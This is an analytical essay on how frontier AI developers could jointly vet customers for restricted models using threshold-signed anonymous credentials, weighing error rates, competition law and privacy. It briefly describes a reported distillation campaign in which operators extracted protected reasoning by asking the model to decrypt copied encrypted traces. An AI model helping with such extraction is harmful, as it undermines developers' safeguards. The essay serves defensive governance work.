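Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what their March 2025 agreement covers: weaknesses in models, threats (such as likely attackers and the technical signs of an attack), and dangerous capabilities. Members may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* says they have exchanged software vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The agreement's list does not include customer approvals, although a warning about an attacker could lead a member to reject that attacker's application.

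The companies have been more cautious about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect it. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes the testimony, attributes this caution to competition law. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says that companies fear prosecution if they share large amounts of user data or information used to set prices.

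In September, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That work falls well short of jointly approving customers.

### Resold accounts and copied models

An operation that OpenAI stopped in July 2026 shows the kind of attack a joint credential might face. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, the internal record of how it works through a task. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that on July 24 and 25 OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each,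 which is far too few to trigger an ordinary usage limit. By July 28 there were 15,000 suspicious users.

OpenAI said people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI were behind a core part of the operation, but it published no evidence. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Outsiders can't easily measure how much of that change came from distillation and how much from the foreign developers' own progress.

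According to Johnson, security experts at Google and elsewhere say Chinese companies buy thousands of accounts on black or grey markets and use them to send millions of prompts.

OpenAI closes thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A reseller can replace an ordinary account cheaply. An approval that required vetting would be harder to replace, but requiring one protects only the models that ordinary accounts can't access.

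### A design for five developers

Suppose five AI developers each offer a restricted model for security work, and each holds one share of a threshold key. A security firm wants to use all five models. If at least three developers approve the firm, it gets a wallet of 1,000 coins that expires at the end of the month. The wallet certifies that three developers have checked the firm's identity, line of work and account security, and have approved it for a particular level of access.

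The wallet can't certify that a particular job is legitimate. OpenAI writes that wider access requires more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Alice's firm may be genuine and still attack a system whose owner never hired it. The developer that runs the model has to look for signs of such an attack in the queries, or ask the firm for the owner's written permission.

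Alice sends the same application to all five developers. Each one checks it independently, for instance by calling the firm on a number from the company register instead of the number on the form. Once three have approved, her software records a hash of its wallet request on the developers' shared ledger, so that one approval can't yield two wallets. The software then collects three partial signatures and combines them.

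Each coin opens one session. When Alice spends a coin at B, B's server uses the group's public key to check the signature, the access level and the month. It also looks up the serial number on the shared ledger before it starts the session.

The number of tokens each coin covers matters for large customers, because preparing a payment takes about 35 milliseconds of processor time. If NATO needed one coin per 1,000 tokens, it would spend 300 million coins in its busiest month, and preparing the payments would keep four processors busy all month. If each coin covered a session of a million tokens, one processor could prepare the month's payments in less than three hours.

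The developers also need rules for changes in membership and for break-ins:

| Event | What the developers do | Effect on Alice's wallet |
|---|---|---|
| F joins only as a provider | Give F the public key and access to the ledger | She can also spend coins at F |
| F joins as an authority | Give F a share, and decide whether to require four approvals | None |
| E leaves | Renew the shares without E and delete the old ones | It stays valid until it expires, but not at E |
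| A thief copies C's share | Renew the shares, and recheck customers whom only two others approved | None, unless her firm fails the recheck |
| A thief copies three shares | Generate a new key and install it on every server | She needs a new wallet |
| An intruder controls D's server | Ignore D's reports until D has removed the intruder | None elsewhere, but the intruder can let anyone use D's model |

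### One approval, three or five

The developers could require one approval, three or all five. To compare these rules, suppose each developer has a 10% chance of approving an unsuitable applicant and a 20% chance of rejecting a genuine one. If the developers decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Approvals needed | Unsuitable applicant succeeds | Genuine applicant fails | Developers who can exclude a customer by refusing |
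|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% | 1 |

A quorum of three out of five developers makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single developer, who would admit 10% of unsuitable applicants and reject 20% of genuine ones.

If one developer's approval is enough to issue the joint credential, the credential is worse than the current system. Today, an unsuitable applicant who tries all five developers has a 41% chance of being approved by at least one, but gets access only to the models of the developers that approve. With a joint credential, a single approval would give the applicant access to all five developers' models.

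Requiring all five approvals excludes most genuine applicants and gives every developer a veto. It also takes longer. If the developers take 2, 5, 9, 20 and 45 days to approve Alice's firm, she waits 9 days under the three-of-five rule and 45 under the unanimous one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have limited time to strengthen their systems before advanced attack tools become widely available. If so, a month's delay could leave a hospital or a power company exposed.

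Joint vetting may not save the developers any work. A customer who uses two developers today is checked twice, but the three-of-five rule requires at least three checks. The rule reduces the number of checks only for customers who use four or five developers.

### The argument for three of five

The case for the three-of-five rule rests on four premises:

1. Wrongful approval is a main way for dangerous users to get access.
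2. The developers' mistakes and security failures are independent.
3. Each developer can judge an applicant for itself.
4. Each developer will refuse its restricted model to anyone without the credential.

If all four are true, the rule closes an important gap. Just Security points out that several American companies may have comparable models, and that access to any one of these models could be enough for distillation. If every developer follows the joint rule, an attacker has to fool three developers, instead of only the most careless one when each vets separately.

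### Whether wrongful approval is the main threat

The July operation, the best-documented abuse, doesn't clearly support the first premise, because the reports on it give no indication that its users had passed any special vetting. A genuine customer may have opened an account that was later resold, and Alice's firm could deserve all its approvals and still sell its access next month.

The best reply is that attackers use ordinary accounts because these still give them much of what they want. As developers put more dangerous abilities behind vetting, attackers will have more reason to seek vetting. Suppose the people behind the July operation had submitted 15,000 false applications. At the error rates above, one developer would have approved about 1,500, and a three-of-five rule would have let through about 130.

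This is a big improvement, but most of the reduction comes from vetting applicants at all. Even 130 wallets may be too many. With 1,000 coins each, they would allow 130,000 sessions. The July operation sent 16,000 prompts in its two reported days, which 16 wallets would have covered even at one prompt per session. Smaller wallets and close monitoring would therefore matter at least as much as the number of approvals.

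### When five approvals are really one

Developers can fail together because they share software or cloud providers, or because they copy each other's decisions. Vetting takes time, and a busy reviewer at one developer may reasonably think that another developer's approval of a firm is sufficient.

A three-of-five rule protects much less if even one or two authorities copy another's decisions. If only B copies A, an unsuitable applicant's chance of success rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. If B and C both copy A, it rises to 10%, because A's approval guarantees two more, and D and E can't reach three on their own. A then decides every application alone, although each credential still has three valid signatures. If everyone copies A, the chance is also 10%, and changing the threshold has no effect.

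The developers could make copying harder by keeping their decisions secret until all have decided. Each would post a hash of its answer combined with a random number, then reveal both after a deadline. The random number prevents the others from discovering the answer by hashing "yes" and "no". B then can't read A's answer on the ledger before the deadline, but could still learn it privately from someone at A.

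All five developers can also have a financial incentive to approve the same customer. A wallet works with every developer, so a big customer that A approves may spend money with B as well. Developers could also agree to approve each other's customers. Making developers pay when their approvals go wrong would give them a reason to check properly, but this requires a record of who approved each customer, which a shared threshold signature doesn't provide.

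### What each developer can find out

Some developers know more about an applicant than others. A may have served Alice's firm for three years and know how it behaves, while E has only an application form and a website. E could ask A, but that would encourage E to copy A's decision and might involve sharing the kind of user data the companies' lawyers worry about.

Karantaidou and colleagues suggest that different signers could certify different facts about a user, but this doesn't solve the problem. If developer A checks identity, B checks the line of work and C checks account security, the credential has three signatures but only one developer has checked each fact. A criminal with a real passport would have to fool only B about their work and C about their account security.

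The premise is more plausible if all five developers check a few basic facts using different sources. E can look up a firm's owners, telephone one of its clients and ask for a video call with its staff without knowing anything about its past queries. But some facts, such as an organisation's login security, are hard for any outsider to check. If all five let organisations attest to their own login security, as OpenAI has done, they would all rely on one statement by the applicant.

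### Customers who come without a credential

A developer loses money when it refuses customers, and it can make exceptions that the others never see. It might also openly keep its own customer list, for instance because it already had a contract with a government. Suppose D accepts either the joint credential or its own approval. An unsuitable applicant's chance of getting into at least one of the five models then rises from 0.9% to slightly over 10%, because D can let the applicant in without the other developers' approval.

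The developers could answer that D's model is only one of five, so the rule still protects the other four. That protection matters if the models differ a lot or an attacker needs several of them, but much less if one model is enough to build a weapon or train a copy.

Companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, including SpaceXAI and smaller developers, pose the same problem. Models that anyone can download are also catching up. Just Security cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that these models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber abilities in mid-2026. Even a perfect credential might therefore keep a given ability from attackers for only about half a year. That delay could still be useful if defenders use it to fix their software.

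The obvious way to make the fourth premise hold is a binding promise by all five developers not to serve anyone without the credential, but competition law makes that risky.

### Competition law

US law prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some as illegal per se, without examining their effects in detail, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. According to Just Security, an agreement to limit who gets new models could resemble a restriction on output, which may be illegal per se, and public safety is a weak defense even under the rule of reason. A joint refusal to serve particular customers could also look like a boycott.

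US antitrust agencies have given companies little guidance on cooperating with rivals. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and asked for comments to help develop new ones in February 2026. The FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics.

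A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to deal with certain serious AI risks. These include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran when it significantly threatens national security. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. An article in Just Security interprets the bill as covering joint limits on a model's initial release. It is less clear whether a permanent system for approving customers would count. The article was written by supporters of the bill who had developed an earlier proposal for it.

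Others distrust the companies' motives. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits to development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse.

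Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

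Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Hetzscholdt (2026) discusses one such case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, which began in September and accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of a pact to slow development. Customers in Europe would also make EU competition law relevant.

The legal risk is substantive because five leading developers with a joint veto could abuse it. Suppose a startup asks for access to restricted models so that it can build a security product that competes with one of A's. A has a reason to refuse, and under the three-of-five rule it needs two allies to block the credential. They could easily disguise the refusal as a precaution against distillation. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says that OpenAI's new terms restrict customers from using its models' outputs to train replacements and require approval for companies that resell access. One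 developer can set such terms for its own service, but if five rivals jointly exclude anyone who might train a competing model, they protect themselves from new competitors as well as from foreign copying.

The developers would reduce this danger by publishing their criteria, giving written reasons for every refusal and allowing appeals to somebody outside the group. The staff who vet customers should not see the other developers' prices. The developers could also ask the Justice Department to review the scheme in advance. A group planning a permanent scheme has time for this, although Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found an urgent flaw.

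The developers would face less legal risk if each could still serve customers without the credential, but then the fourth premise would fail. A law requiring every developer to check the credential would address both problems, because the developers would be obeying a rule instead of making a private agreement.

### Anonymous use and abuse investigations

OpenAI found the July operation by comparing the behaviour of thousands of accounts. If the customers had paid with anonymous coins, OpenAI would still have seen 16,000 similar prompts, but it could not have told whether they came from 4,000 customers or 16, and it would not have known whom to ban. The double-spending tags wouldn't have helped, because a distiller doesn't need to spend a coin twice.

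Slamanig distinguishes protection against verifiers who pool their records, against the issuer, and against the issuer and verifiers working together. Here the developers are both issuers and verifiers, so customers need the third kind. Even this protection hides a customer only among others with the same visible attributes. If 12 firms have the highest access level, a coin of that level must come from one of them, and a query that names one of a firm's clients may identify the firm.

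Slamanig notes that a user can also adopt a pseudonym with a particular service. In this design, each developer could publish a number, and Alice would raise it to the power of her secret key. With the small numbers used earlier, suppose her key is 6, A's number is 2 and B's is 3. Modulo 23, her pseudonym is 2⁶ = 18 at A and 3⁶ = 16 at B. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the pseudonym was made with the key in her wallet. A could then see that all her sessions belong to one customer and ban pseudonym 18. With full-size numbers, A and B could not tell that their two pseudonyms belong to the same customer.

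However, a distiller banned by A could carry on at B. If all five developers used the same number for each customer for a month, they could recognise a banned customer everywhere without knowing its name, but they could also combine a month of its queries. The developers could also have each payment include the customer's encrypted name, readable only if three of the five agree. That would allow a proper investigation, but three developers could also secretly identify a customer who had done nothing wrong.

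A mistaken ban also does more harm when developers share it. 机器之心 describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" and restored 11 days later with an apology. Under a joint ban, the researcher would have lost all five services for those 11 days. A sensible rule would let each developer block a customer from its own service immediately but require three developers to cancel the credential everywhere. If the wallets were fully anonymous, the developers could only refuse to issue the next one, so a banned customer might keep its access for up to a month. Weekly wallets would cut this to a week at most.

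Anonymity has some value even for vetted customers. A security firm's queries may reveal unfixed flaws in its clients' systems, and the developer reading them may sell a competing service. But these customers have already shown their identity documents, and the models they use are among those developers most need to monitor. Full anonymity is better suited to prepaid credits for ordinary models.

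### Simpler arrangements

A public regulator could issue the credentials instead. It could legally require every developer to check them, including companies that would never join a voluntary group, and customers could challenge its decisions in court. The regulator could still split its signing key among several offices to protect against theft. The main drawback is that one government would control access for everyone. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days. A joint credential would give foreign customers little more protection against such controls if most of the developers were American.

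The developers could also bring in outside authorities, such as a national cyber agency and a university security centre. A customer might then need approval from three of the five developers and one of the two outsiders. If the outsiders make independent mistakes at the same rates as the developers, an unsuitable applicant's chance of success falls from 0.9% to about 0.16%, while the share of genuine applicants who fail rises from 5.8% to 9.6%. The outsiders wouldn't gain from making a sale or excluding a competitor. They could also hear appeals and hold the key for unmasking customers, so that the developers couldn't unmask anyone alone. But they would need money and staff, and if the developers paid for these, the outsiders might hesitate to refuse an important customer.

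For restricted models, the most practical option is probably to name the customer and use ordinary signatures. Each developer that approves Alice's firm would sign a statement giving the firm's name, access level and expiry date. Alice would show these statements to whichever developer she wants to use. Developer B might accept any two approvals, while developer D might require its own and one other. Because each developer sets its own rule, the arrangement looks less like a joint restriction, but the developers would still need legal advice before they shared information about customers.

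Independent keys would also let the developers start with two members and add more later, and would show which developer approved a customer that turned out to be dangerous. A can withdraw its approval of a customer by adding the firm to a public list, which the others check before each session.

The customer is not anonymous, as is already the case with OpenAI's programme. It may also have to explain missing signatures. If Alice shows B approvals from A and C, B may wonder whether D and E refused her or she never asked them.
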